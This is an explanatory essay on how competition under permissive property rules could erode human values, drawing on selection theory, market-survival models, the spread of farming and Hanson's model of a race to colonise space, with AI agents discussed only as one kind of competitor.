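# Competition under permissive rules and the erosion of human values

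## The question and the concepts it uses

Value erosion is the lasting loss, through competition, of traits or aims that people now value, such as leisure, play, care for others, and perhaps consciousness. It is a gradual change in who holds resources and what they do with them, and it could happen even if everyone kept the peace and paid their debts. Much writing about the dangers of advanced AI instead concerns sudden events, such as a war or a machine seizing control.

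Suppose that advanced AI arrives and no one plans what follows. The world fills with agents of many kinds: people with capable AI assistants, firms with hardly any human staff, and AI systems that own property and trade on their own account. All of them hold their property securely, and none may steal or use violence. Otherwise, an agent may pursue any aim, including making as many copies of itself as it can afford. Such an order is a permissive rule framework, meaning that it forbids a few acts and otherwise leaves agents free. Its prohibitions are ground rules, which are general rules of conduct, such as "no theft", that apply to everyone and do not name a result. A designed end is an outcome or a set of values that someone has chosen and that the order exists to produce, such as a tenth of all wealth going to music.

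A permissive framework appeals mostly because people who disagree about what is good can all live under it. But society can still move in a direction that nobody planned. If some kinds of agents grow faster than others, the faster-growing kinds will come to make up most of the population, whether or not anyone likes them.

### Selection without birth

Selection is change in the make-up of a population that occurs because some inheritable traits spread faster than others. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions, which are variation (members of the population differ), differential spread (members with some traits survive and multiply at higher rates than others), and inheritance (offspring resemble their parents). While all three hold, the population changes. Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open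 and counted culture as one possibility, so the logic applies beyond animals and genes.

The conditions for selection include neither scarcity nor fighting. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster becomes a larger part of the mixture, although neither harms the other. Selection can therefore continue in the peaceful world described above, because a ban on theft and violence removes the fighting but not the differences in growth.

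In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) gave a numerical example of a similar case. Every individual splits into two of its own type, so both types have the same number of offspring, but type A splits after one day and type B after two. A therefore multiplies by 2 each day and B by √2, or about 1.41. If the two types start in equal numbers, after ten days each original A has become 1,024 and each original B has become 32, so A makes up 97 per cent of the population. This happens even though no B has been harmed and there are 32 times as many Bs as before.

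Godfrey-Smith also loosened the conditions in ways that make them easier to apply to firms and software. Offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals drawn at random. Variation need not be blind, so a product that a designer improves on purpose can still undergo selection. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, because preference and choice play a part in many cases of "natural" selection too.

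The general bookkeeping is an equation due to the population geneticist George Price. Take a set of agents with equal wealth. Let z be the share of income that an agent spends on leisure, and w the factor by which its wealth grows over some period, with bars for averages. Then the average of z, counted per unit of wealth, changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

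If agents with more leisure grow more slowly, the covariance is negative and lowers average leisure. The other term measures changes within each agent or line of descent. If people take more leisure as they get richer, this term raises the average, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) points out that the equation doesn't refer to biology. It requires some similarity between one iteration and the next, but not birth.

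Wealth is the clearest case. An investor who keeps to one habit of saving and investing carries that habit forward along with the money it earns, so reinvestment preserves the habit as inheritance would. A lineage here means an agent together with its copies, descendants or reinvested wealth. *Market Competition and Selection*, by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2007), reviews models of this process. In one of their own, from 1992, each trader has a rule for how much to save and a rule for what to buy, and the market selects among rules by the expected growth rate of the wealth share they bring. If a single trader has the rule with the highest expected growth rate, that trader ends up with all the wealth in the economy.

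The best rule by that measure need not be the wisest one. Blume and Easley show that when people cannot trade against every risk, over-optimistic traders can push asset prices so high that rational traders prefer to consume more now and save less. That choice is right given the rational traders' own preferences, but it makes them vanish from the market. Selection among firms can be even less orderly, because profits depend on prices and prices move as capital changes hands. In some models, inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. "Selected" therefore implies only "best at spreading". Some of these processes do settle, however. *Evolution in pecunia* (2021) models investment strategies that compete for capital where dividends themselves rise with the money invested, and still finds a unique evolutionarily stable strategy, while some of the others die out.

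Software can lack variation, even though it is very easy to copy. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a language model that copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) replicates but cannot evolve, because the copy is perfect. In Hintze's experiments, small models that passed on a text with occasional errors did evolve. The argument about perfect copies holds for a single lineage, but not for a population that starts out mixed. In Godfrey-Smith's example, every split is also perfect, yet A still comes to greatly outnumber B. With exact copying, existing variants can become more or less common, but copying creates no new ones. At present, human developers constantly supply new variants.

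Practices can spread even when nothing copies the agent that uses them. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. After Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to rivals, the company replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Its competitor's design spread even though Microsoft survived. AI agents could inherit traits in similar ways, when a firm customises an older agent, when an agent designs a successor that resembles it, or when one agent imitates another. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse the architecture and data that worked last time.

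So the conditions are easy to meet. A population that meets them will change, but they don't determine how fast or in what direction. A trait that doesn't affect growth has a covariance of zero and can persist indefinitely. Hendrycks also argues that competition will favour selfish AI agents, which is a much stronger claim and depends on which traits increase growth in the agents' environment.

### Labour, directing values and valued things

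Discussions of AI and human displacement often fail to distinguish who does the work, whose values direct it, and what those values are about, though one of these can change without the others. Suppose a widow leaves a fund to keep a village choir going. The managers who invest the money do the work, her wishes direct it, and the choir is what she valued. If an AI system replaces the managers and invests better than they did, the choir is better off, and human values still direct the work although humans no longer do it.

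That is roughly the hopeful picture of an economy in which machines do nearly every job more cheaply than people can. Humans live on what they own, and the machines work for human purposes. This assumes that AI systems pursue their owners' aims, and getting them to do so is the hard problem of AI alignment. Even if someone solves it, the choir's fund may exist alongside another of the same size whose instructions are to reinvest everything it earns. If the two earn the same return, the reinvesting fund grows faster each year by whatever the choir costs. The singing goes on, but people who care about singing control a falling share of the world's wealth. This is relative loss, a shrinking share of all resources, as opposed to absolute loss, a shrinking amount of them.

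The fund's trustees might also grow nervous, cut the choir's money until times improve, and never restore it. The directing values would then formally remain, but the valued thing would be gone. Losing a job to a machine is different from losing either the directing values or the valued thing, and may not be a loss of value at all to someone who has enough to live on. Arguments about value erosion concern the directing values and the valued things, so evidence that human workers cannot compete with AI does not by itself support those arguments.

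### Evolutionary futures and the spread of farming

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls the outcome at issue an "evolutionary future". This is a future, brought about by competition, that hardly any of the dominant actors would have chosen if they could have set the world's course before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied does not count, because it is a bargain they might have struck. Competition that someone sets up for a purpose, such as politicians' competition for votes, does not count either.

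Assadi's definition leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, and one could turn out well. Value erosion, a term Assadi credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, adds the judgement that something worth having has been lost. A borderline case that bears directly on permissive frameworks arises when people deliberately adopt the ground rules with no idea where they will lead. These people have chosen the competition but not its result, and by Assadi's test that result may still be a world that almost nobody would have picked.

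Assadi sees two ways competition could lock in a particular future. Technology may stop advancing, so that whatever practices are advantageous at that point stay dominant. Or competition may change what agents want, in which case a later chance to choose would come too late because competition would already have shaped the values of those choosing.

The historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same amount of land than foragers did, so farming societies could support more people, and they tended to win when growing populations led to fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. No one could have coordinated a different outcome across the Stone Age world. Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one made the decision.

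Farming seems to have been worse than foraging in the effort it took. Bowles (2011), in *The cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that foragers got about 50 per cent more calories from an hour of work, and attributed farming's early success mainly to social, military and demographic advantages. This fits Assadi's account, because farmers filled the land as a result of farming's yield per acre, not its yield per hour of work.

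The skeletal evidence is less uniform. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review in which 14 analyses, covering Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, found that people became shorter, though in some regions stature held steady or rose. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a "mosaic" of changes, in which differences in diet, body size and disease were much less distinct in many places than the classic story suggests. Many early farmers ate worse than foragers, but we can't safely say that all of them did.

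Research also shows that farming spread by both routes described in the discussion of selection. In Anatolia, local foragers took up farming. In Europe, the population itself changed as early farmers from western Anatolia and the Aegean moved in from about 8,600 years ago, according to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) fitted simulations to the ancestry of 618 Neolithic individuals and to the speed of the farming frontier, roughly a kilometre a year. In the best match, fewer than 0.1 per cent of farmers converted a forager in any year, so farming spread across Europe mostly because farming populations expanded.

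The spread of farming shows that a way of life can take over the world without anyone choosing it, even if it harms the people who live it in some ways. But foragers lost their land partly in fights, and secure property would have let them keep it. The example therefore can't show that the same would happen in the peaceful world of AI agents, where nobody is allowed to take anything from anyone else.

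Modern life offers evidence on the other side, since many practices survive that look like competitive handicaps. Assadi's example, admittedly a controversial one, is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. Assadi suspects that the room for such practices is temporary. Wealth per person is now far above subsistence, but if growth has a ceiling and population does not stop rising, the surplus will eventually disappear. Technology has also changed so fast lately that no set of institutions has had time to become dominant before the conditions that favoured it passed. These are reasons not to rely too heavily on the last two centuries as evidence, and little more. The argument about surplus, in particular, requires populations to resume growing until they have used it up.

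### The question about rules

The modern form of the worry goes back to the economist Robin Hanson, who modelled a race to colonise space in 1998, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2004 and again in 2014 whether competition among digital minds might eliminate much of what makes life worth living. Both wrote well before AI systems could do much paid work. Assadi names three things that might prevent such an outcome: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack.

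A more modest hope is that a permissive framework needs only one or two further prohibitions. But selection acts on differences in growth, so a rule can affect the drift only if it slows some lineages relative to others. A limit on how fast any agent may copy itself applies to everyone and prescribes no outcome, but somebody must set the limit, and it most restricts the agents that care most about copying. A ban on creating agents that want growth for its own sake is more direct, and it condemns an aim outright. Taxes on unused resources, protected reserves and many other measures fall between these two, and it is often unclear whether a given measure regulates conduct or implicitly favours a way of life. The central question is whether any rule strong enough to stop the drift must already depend on a judgement about which ends are good. If so, people would have to settle at least part of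 their disagreement about the good before the competition begins, rather than agree on rules and postpone it.

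## How selection works when property is secure

A few lines of algebra show how fast the choir's fund loses ground to the one that reinvests everything. Let every lineage earn the same return r on its wealth. Each period, lineage i spends a fraction c_i of its wealth on things it values that do not help it grow, such as singing or long holidays. Its wealth therefore grows at the rate

$$g_i = r - c_i$$

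Let x_i be the lineage's share of all wealth, and let ḡ be the average growth rate, counting each lineage in proportion to its share. The share then changes at the rate

$$x_i' = x_i\,(g_i - \bar g)$$

This is the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory. Every lineage earns the same return r, so r cancels out, and g_i − ḡ equals c̄ − c_i, where c̄ is average spending on valued things. A lineage therefore loses share whenever it spends more than average on these things, whether returns are high or low.

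It follows that average spending falls:

$$\bar c' = \sum_i c_i x_i' = \sum_i x_i c_i(\bar c - c_i) = \bar c^2 - \sum_i x_i c_i^2 = -\mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The average rate of spending falls at a speed equal to the variance of c, which measures how much lineages differ in their spending. The average approaches the lowest rate of any lineage, which may be well above zero.

The derivation assumes that spending on valued things does not affect returns. But rested people may work better, so lineages that take holidays may earn more. If returns differ, average spending changes at the rate Cov(r, c) − Var(c), and holidays spread if the covariance is larger than the variance. So the drift threatens leisure, care or art only to the extent that they cost more than they bring in. The derivation also assumes that habits are fixed. Finally, c measures a lineage's current spending, which may not reflect what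 it ultimately wants. For example, a fund that saves for a century to build an opera house counts as spending nothing during that century.

The algebra also makes the more restrictive assumption that all income comes from wealth. Today, someone who spends everything still has next month's wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, argues that the need for workers has also limited savers' gains. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, so as capital accumulates, returns fall and wages rise. Once machines can do all the work, this effect ends and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. The algebra therefore describes the last two centuries poorly, but would describe a fully automated economy much better.

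### Losing share while getting richer

Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth and both earn 10 per cent a period. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 2 per cent of its wealth each period, a fifth of its income, on a choir and so grows at 8 per cent. After 100 periods the second lineage owns about 14 per cent of all wealth, and after 250 periods about 1 per cent. Across both lineages, spending on valued things falls from 1 per cent of total wealth at the start to below 0.3 per cent by period 100. Yet by then the second lineage is about 2,200 times richer than at the start, and its choir budget has grown by the same factor.

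The loss is only relative, and how much it matters depends on what people care about. People who want excellent choirs to exist have done extremely well, but those who want most of the world's resources to go to music, or to anything besides further growth, have almost entirely lost.

The drift is slow here because the two fortunes grow at similar rates, so the ratio between them doubles only about every 38 periods. If both lineages earned 100 per cent a period and the choir still took a fifth of its lineage's income, that lineage's share would fall to 14 per cent in about 17 periods. But if the choir still took only 2 per cent of wealth, the drift would be slower than in the original example. Trammell expects interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 per cent, so the speed of the drift would depend heavily on whether people's spending rises in proportion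 to their income.

### When a smaller share becomes a smaller amount

A bigger budget helps the choir only if prices don't rise even faster. Suppose that the choir needs concert halls, that each hall needs a plot of land, and that there are only T plots. Energy or computing sites would work the same way if nobody could add more of them. Let the total rent on land be a constant fraction s of all wealth W, so that one plot costs sW/T. The lineage owns x_iW and spends a fraction c_i of it on plots, so the number it can rent is

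$$h_i = \frac{c_i x_i W}{sW/T} = \frac{c_i}{s}\,T x_i$$

Total wealth cancels out. The number of plots depends on the lineage's share, which is falling, and not on how rich the lineage is. If the choir could rent 100 plots at the start, the illustration continues like this:

| | Start | After 100 periods | After 250 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choir lineage's share of wealth | 50% | 14% | 1% |
| Choir's budget, as a multiple of the start | 1 | 2,200 | 230 million |
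| Rent of one plot, as a multiple of the start | 1 | 8,000 | 11 billion |
| Plots the choir can rent | 100 | 28 | 2 |

The relative loss has become an absolute one. If every concert needs a hall, there will be fewer concerts. But if the choir can use less land and more of something whose price stays constant, such as recording equipment, its output may still grow. In a standard model where each input takes a constant share of the budget, land would have to take about 86 per cent of the budget before the choir's output fell over the first 100 periods. An absolute loss therefore requires the valued activity to depend very heavily on the scarce input.

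The illustration also assumes that total wealth can grow indefinitely, which would be impossible if production ran short of land or energy. Trammell estimates that the owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income. That share may stay low for a long time, but would presumably approach 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories filled the world. If total output could then grow no further, a lineage with a shrinking share of wealth could buy less overall, whatever it wanted to buy.

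In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) models humans and machines symmetrically, as entities that absorb resources, supply labour and multiply at a rate that depends on what they absorb. Production uses both kinds of labour and an input that cannot be reproduced, such as land or energy. Unproductive machines only compete with humans for resources, while more productive ones can benefit humans. But machines can also accumulate resources within ordinary property rights by being more productive or more patient, and Korinek argues that the scarcity of irreproducible inputs is what endangers humanity. The model does not require machines to be conscious. Korinek adds that meeting human needs takes more human labour than meeting machine needs, so the goods machines use would get cheaper faster than the goods humans use.

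People who live on wages are in a worse position than the choir. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* points out that even if comparative advantage always leaves some work worth hiring humans for, that work may not pay enough to live on. People need a minimum amount of food and space, and if new uses for land and energy make both more expensive, wages may not cover those needs. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution* quotes a similar result from Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, that when land becomes the limit on growth, human real wages fall and the owners of irreproducible resources collect all the rents.

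Secure property gives owners more protection. A choir that owns its hall pays no rent, and rising land prices make it richer. However small its share of world wealth becomes, it can keep singing there as long as it can pay its other costs without selling the hall. But the rent it could earn by letting the hall keeps growing, and if one generation of trustees sells, the choir may never be able to buy it back. Ownership also protects only those who already own something. By Trammell's figure, about 25 per cent of Americans have no wealth or have debts greater than their assets.

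### Which investors gain wealth

In the illustration both lineages earn the same certain return, whereas real investors take risks and differ in skill. Blume and Easley's 1992 model allows for both, and their *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) describes the rule that wins. Each period, one of several states occurs, such as rain or drought. For each state, traders can buy a security that pays one unit if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. The winning rule is to save at least as large a fraction of wealth as any other trader, and to divide the savings among the securities in proportion to the true probabilities. If the chance of rain is 60 per cent, the trader puts 60 per cent of savings on rain and 40 per cent on drought, whatever the prices.

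Over many periods, the most successful investment rule is the one that maximises the expected logarithm of growth, known as the Kelly rule. When securities that pay only if it rains are cheap, betting everything on rain has a higher expected return, but the first drought wipes the trader out. Trammell applies the idea to a fully automated economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, over time it becomes nearly certain that people who roughly follow the Kelly rule will own almost everything.

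Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé found a similar result in a market where assets pay dividends, which traders partly consume and partly reinvest. Among strategies that keep fixed proportions of wealth in each asset, exactly one survives from every starting point, and it resembles the Kelly rule. This line of research assumes that all traders consume at the same rate, which isolates the effect of their investment choices. The choir illustration holds investments equal and varies consumption.

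The two can also offset each other. For an economy with bounded output and a security for every state, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

$$s_i = \log \beta_i - I(p, p_i)$$

Here β_i is the trader's patience. For a trader whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, it is the fraction of wealth saved each period. I measures how far the trader's beliefs p_i are from the true probabilities p, and is zero if they match. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption tends to zero. This is an absolute loss, because total output cannot grow to make up for a shrinking share.

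If a trader thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent when it is really 60, the mistake lowers the trader's index by about 0.02, roughly as much as saving 2 per cent less of their wealth each period. So a choir's trustees who forecast correctly could about keep up with a thriftier rival who made this mistake, but not with a thriftier rival who forecast equally well. Trammell expects differences in investing talent to stop mattering eventually, because anyone who pays the same price will get the same AI advice. If so, the trustees would lose their main way to make up for what they spend.

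Large fortunes may still earn higher returns than small ones, because some investments have fixed costs or admit only big investors. Initial wealth could then decide some contests that depend only on spending habits in the simple model. For example, a wealthy lineage that supports choirs might outgrow a poorer one that supports nothing.

### How far the results extend

Economists studied these models mainly to find out whether markets eliminate irrational traders. Álvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, proved that they do if traders are equally patient, securities exist for every risk, and total output stays within bounds. Under these conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. Later work has found many exceptions when one of the conditions fails, or when traders have different kinds of preferences.

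If output grows without limit, survival also depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. Those who tire of it slowly have more reason to save for a richer future, and Blume and Easley show that such a trader can end up with nearly all consumption in a fast-growing economy, even with a lower survival index. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs to dominate. When investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs are eventually eliminated, but in the paper's calibrations the process is "excessively slow". Slow selection may give people a long time to respond to the drift.

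Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studies traders whose dislike of risk is separate from their willingness to move consumption between periods. Over broad ranges of plausible preference parameters, the traders with less accurate beliefs either dominate or survive indefinitely alongside the more accurate ones. The second outcome is more encouraging for anyone worried about value drift, because it shows that selection need not leave only one type. But Borovička's traders differ in their beliefs, not in what they value, so the result does not carry over directly.

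An agent that performs nearly as well as its competitors can still fail to survive. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies learning algorithms that minimise regret, which is the gap between an agent's results and those of the best strategy in hindsight. An agent's average regret can shrink to zero while its share of wealth also shrinks to zero, because wealth depends on the accumulated gap. If an agent's shortfall in log wealth grows like the logarithm of time, the average shortfall per period approaches zero, but the agent's wealth relative to its best rival still falls in proportion to 1/time.

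Firms that serve their owners well can also disappear. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay, with later dividends counting for less. These firms keep only a limited reserve and pay out the rest, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. Firms that keep more money have some chance of surviving for ever. After long enough, almost none of the surviving firms will be ones that maximised the value of their dividends. Owners who take money out to spend are in much the same position as the choir's trustees.

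These exceptions seriously weaken the claim that markets favour rational or well-informed traders, but they weaken the claim that markets favour accumulation much less. The unexpected survivors in the growing economy and in Dutta and Radner's model consume less now or keep more in reserve, as do the over-optimistic traders who outlast rational ones when people cannot trade against every risk. The evidence for value erosion is still only indirect, because these models include play, care and other valued activities only as consumption. How much consumption selection removes depends on how much the most successful lineages choose to consume.

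### What can stop the drift

Selection cannot favour a habit that nobody has. If every lineage spends 2 per cent of its wealth on choirs, spending does not vary, so its average stays the same. But a single lineage that spends nothing can upset this. With 10 per cent returns, it would grow from a millionth of all wealth to half of it in about 750 periods. If returns were 100 per cent and everyone else spent a fifth of their income, it would take about 130 periods.

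So it matters whether anyone wants to accumulate without limit. In a 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas argued that people usually don't. Once they have enough pleasure they seek admiration, he said, and many industrial magnates ended up building libraries. Trammell replied that there are exceptions today and were in the past, and that some people might like to fill the universe with monuments to themselves. Imas had no answer to the suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough. Trammell's position fits the algebra, since a lineage's growth doesn't depend on how common its tastes are, but it still requires the exceptional tastes to last.

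So far, people who accumulated fortunes have mostly not taken over the economy. Trammell attributes this to "dissipation shocks", in which heirs squandered the fortunes or foundations spent them, having received the money without the original owner's habit of saving. Patel added that before index funds it was hard to own a share of the whole economy. A small fraction of the firms of a century ago account for most of the value today, and a family that didn't invest in them fell behind even if it saved diligently. Such luck can outweigh a 2 per cent difference in spending for a long time.

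AI could make inheritance much more reliable. Trammell notes that trusts already allow people to leave wealth to descendants who can't spend it quickly, and that AI agents may be much easier than humans to commit to a fixed policy. People who lived much longer would also pass their fortunes to heirs less often. All of these would preserve habits of saving, though a trust could equally commit to funding choirs forever. This would protect the choirs from careless heirs, but the trust would still lose some of its share of total wealth to any trust that spent less.

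The drift also stops if spending doesn't affect growth, either because a valued activity pays for itself or because a rule such as a tax on accumulation removes the saver's advantage. Falling returns protect the choir's share only if they lead the most committed savers to spend more, because a return common to everyone cancels out of the replicator equation. Imas suggested that falling returns might help, because once people have all the capital they want, investing becomes less attractive and the rich consume more. But the most committed savers are the people least likely to feel that they have enough.

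## Hanson's model of a race for unclaimed resources

The choir's fund and its thriftier rival compete only through what they save, because everything in their world already has an owner. But most of the matter and energy in the universe is unclaimed. If whoever reaches it first may keep it, a lineage can lose out because others reach every new place sooner, even if no one takes anything it already has.

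Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled such a race among settlers who spread from star to star. The immediate purpose was to help astronomers guess what alien civilisations might be like. Carl Sagan and William Newman had already made a selection argument with a gentler conclusion. They reasoned that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, so the ones that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to behave like conquerors. Hanson looked at a later stage. He asked which settlers would be at the outer edge after a very long expansion, if the settlers differed in what they wanted and each colony acted on its own.

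### From seed to seed

Space in the model is mostly empty, with occasional "oases" such as stars. A seed is anything that can travel to an oasis and start a colony there. The colony turns local resources into equipment, grows, and eventually launches seeds of its own. Most of these are lost on the way because they break down or hit dust, but each survivor that finds a free oasis starts a new colony.

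The first seed to land at an oasis owns it. Hanson assumes this because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty oasis against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The model leaves out conquest of settled oases, and in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter, Hanson argues that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. Settlers could therefore race for oases without theft and with hardly any violence. They could do so while obeying every rule of the permissive framework described at the start, because those rules protect what people own but don't cover how people acquire what nobody owns yet.

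Hanson also assumes that everyone has the same technology and that it has stopped improving. Otherwise a late starter with better ships could overtake the leaders, and the outcome would depend on inventions that no one can predict.

### The condition at the frontier

A colony grows for a time s and then launches seeds that fly a distance x at speed v. The time from one landing to the next is therefore T = s + x/v, where s includes any delay in stopping and setting up. The lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. The number of surviving seeds that each colony can expect to deliver is

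$$G = \frac{R(T - x/v)}{C \cdot A}$$

Here R(T − x/v) is the resources the colony has built up by launch, minus those used for the launch site. C is the resources needed for one more seed, so R/C is the number of seeds the colony can send. A is the number that must set out for one to survive the flight, and it rises with distance. C and A also depend on the seeds' speed and resistance to damage. The colonists choose both, along with the lengths of the stay and the flight.

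The strategy that remains at the frontier solves

$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \ge 1$$

That is, the colonists cover as much distance per generation as they can while each colony still leaves at least one successor on average.

At the solution, G is exactly 1, so each colony at the edge founds one new colony on average, however many seeds it launches. If colonies at the edge left two surviving successors each, some could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther and still grow in number despite the extra losses. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. This continues until spreading any faster would make their numbers shrink.

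Suppose, for illustration, that a colony's resources double every ten years, so that after a century it can launch about 1,000 seeds, and that one seed in 1,000 survives a flight of 10 light years at half the speed of light. Each generation takes 100 years of growth and 20 of flight, so the frontier advances at a twelfth of the speed of light. If some colonies spend a tenth of their resources on music just before each launch, they send about 900 seeds, and G falls to 0.9. If a hundred such colonies start at the edge and keep pace with it, the expected number left at the edge after 50 generations is about one half. They can keep up their numbers by growing for another 18 months before each launch, but after 12,000 years they are then about 12 light years behind, which is more than one flight, so they arrive at oases that others already hold.

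It also matters when the colonists spend. Hanson's solution gives the speed of the frontier, w, as

$$\frac{1}{w} = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{m}{\rho}$$

where ρ is the rate at which the colony is still growing when it launches, and m is the rate at which seeds perish per unit of distance at the end of their flight. In the illustration, 1/v is 2 years per light year and m/ρ is 10. Colonists who spent a tenth of their growth on music throughout their stay would lower ρ by a tenth and advance about 8 per cent more slowly, against roughly 1 per cent for those who hold one concert before launch. Music that starts after the last seed has left costs the lineage no speed at all, since it enters neither G nor w.

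The same condition explains how frontier colonists would use their resources. If the risk per light year is constant, making seeds twice as hard to damage reduces the number of launches needed per success to its square root. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are worth a million seeds of double hardness, or a thousand that are twice as hard again. A lineage that needed a trillion plain seeds per success would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each seed of double hardness, and much of what a colony produces could go into armour.

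Yet once the wave has settled into a steady shape, frontier colonists have what Hanson calls infinite patience about investments whose returns keep up with it. They would wait ten thousand years for a gain that arrives at the frontier, though they discount gains that arrive behind it. The markets discussed earlier also tended to favour patient savers, but here patience alone is not enough, because wealth behind the frontier can't be used to claim a share of the next oasis.

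### What the wave leaves behind

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists want resources that support fast growth, so they would skip any oasis where growth would fall below some rate. They would also ignore vast projects, such as mining a star or catching most of its light, if these took too long to yield a return. Stragglers would hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation where they are.

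Hanson meant his model to explain findings like those of a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which showed that local matter intercepts less than 1 per cent of each star's light. Astronomers usually take such findings as evidence that nobody is there, but in Hanson's model a wave of colonists could have passed long ago and left much of the view intact.

This complicates the argument about value erosion, because if the colonists leave the slow resources alone, the burning commons of the title may be a small part of what the universe contains. Neither the paper nor the later chapter estimates the fraction. The model shows what kind of behaviour wins at the edge, but it doesn't determine how much is left for everyone else.

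Hanson also concedes that slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences might follow and use the resources the first wave rejected. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would cover about half the volume in the same time. Lineages that fall behind would therefore not necessarily be confined to a small region, although they would find the best resources gone.

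### Life without luxuries, and the time to prevent it

The 2008 chapter describes these colonists a million years from now as "rapacious and hardscrapple", not as idle gods who sculpt molecular clouds for pleasure. They put almost nothing into luxuries when the same resources could speed up growth or travel, and they neglect what happens to an oasis after their seeds have gone. Hanson likens their lives to those of most wild animals and most people in history, who lived at subsistence level.

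But in Hanson's account, such colonists can still find value, nobility and happiness in a hard life that seems normal to them. His argument implies that surplus would disappear from the frontier, where surplus means anything that reduces growth or speed without increasing either in return. Affection between colonists, or delight in a well-made ship, might survive if it helped the colony to work. The model cannot be used to determine whether it would, because it represents colonists only by their choices about staying and flying.

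An intense race might favour some cooperation. Hanson imagines "threads", groups of related colonists that travel along the same path, keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. A thread that coordinated well would waste less and slowly take up more of the frontier. Selection for speed is therefore compatible with loyalty inside a group, but that loyalty extends only as far as it brings an advantage.

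Whether any of this happens depends on what Hanson calls a crucial era, which begins when competitive settlement of other stars first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth still grows and innovates fast, anyone who defects from an agreed plan can expect richer and better-equipped pursuers. As growth slows, that threat weakens. Once enough colonists with varied enough aims are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre can no longer reach the frontier in time to influence them. An interview from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, raises the same concern: people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so they may want to decide beforehand on some things that should hold for all their descendants.

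Hanson's extreme case is a strong, stable government that keeps every colonist's personality nearly the same for a million years. If all the colonists wanted to expand slowly, expansion would be slow. This uniformity would stop the drift by removing the variation on which selection acts, but enforcing it would be almost the opposite of a permissive framework.

Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants, which gives an expected share of at least a quarter of 1 per cent. The evolutionary method needs personalities that are stable from one generation to the next, enough variety among them, and enough generations. These are nearly Lewontin's conditions. Variety may be the easiest to satisfy, because one or two colonists who put winning above everything else could be enough if the race lasts long enough.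 Similarly, a single lineage that spends nothing can eventually outgrow all the others in a market.

Hanson qualifies this bleak picture. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists at an oasis who give up the race and settle down. Selection against this is weak because the diverted resources are tiny and lie far behind the frontier. These settlers would then fill the region, and invaders could not profitably remove them. Hanson says they would make the dead and empty region behind the frontier lively and full. Their values would depend on more or less arbitrary features of the frontier colonists they descend from. Since most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, those features could determine what most of the future is like.

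### Racing first and living well later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman developed this point into a direct reply. He considered two civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand, and the term "locust-like values" now describes valuing growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they can race just as hard and begin to create good lives only when little is left to claim.

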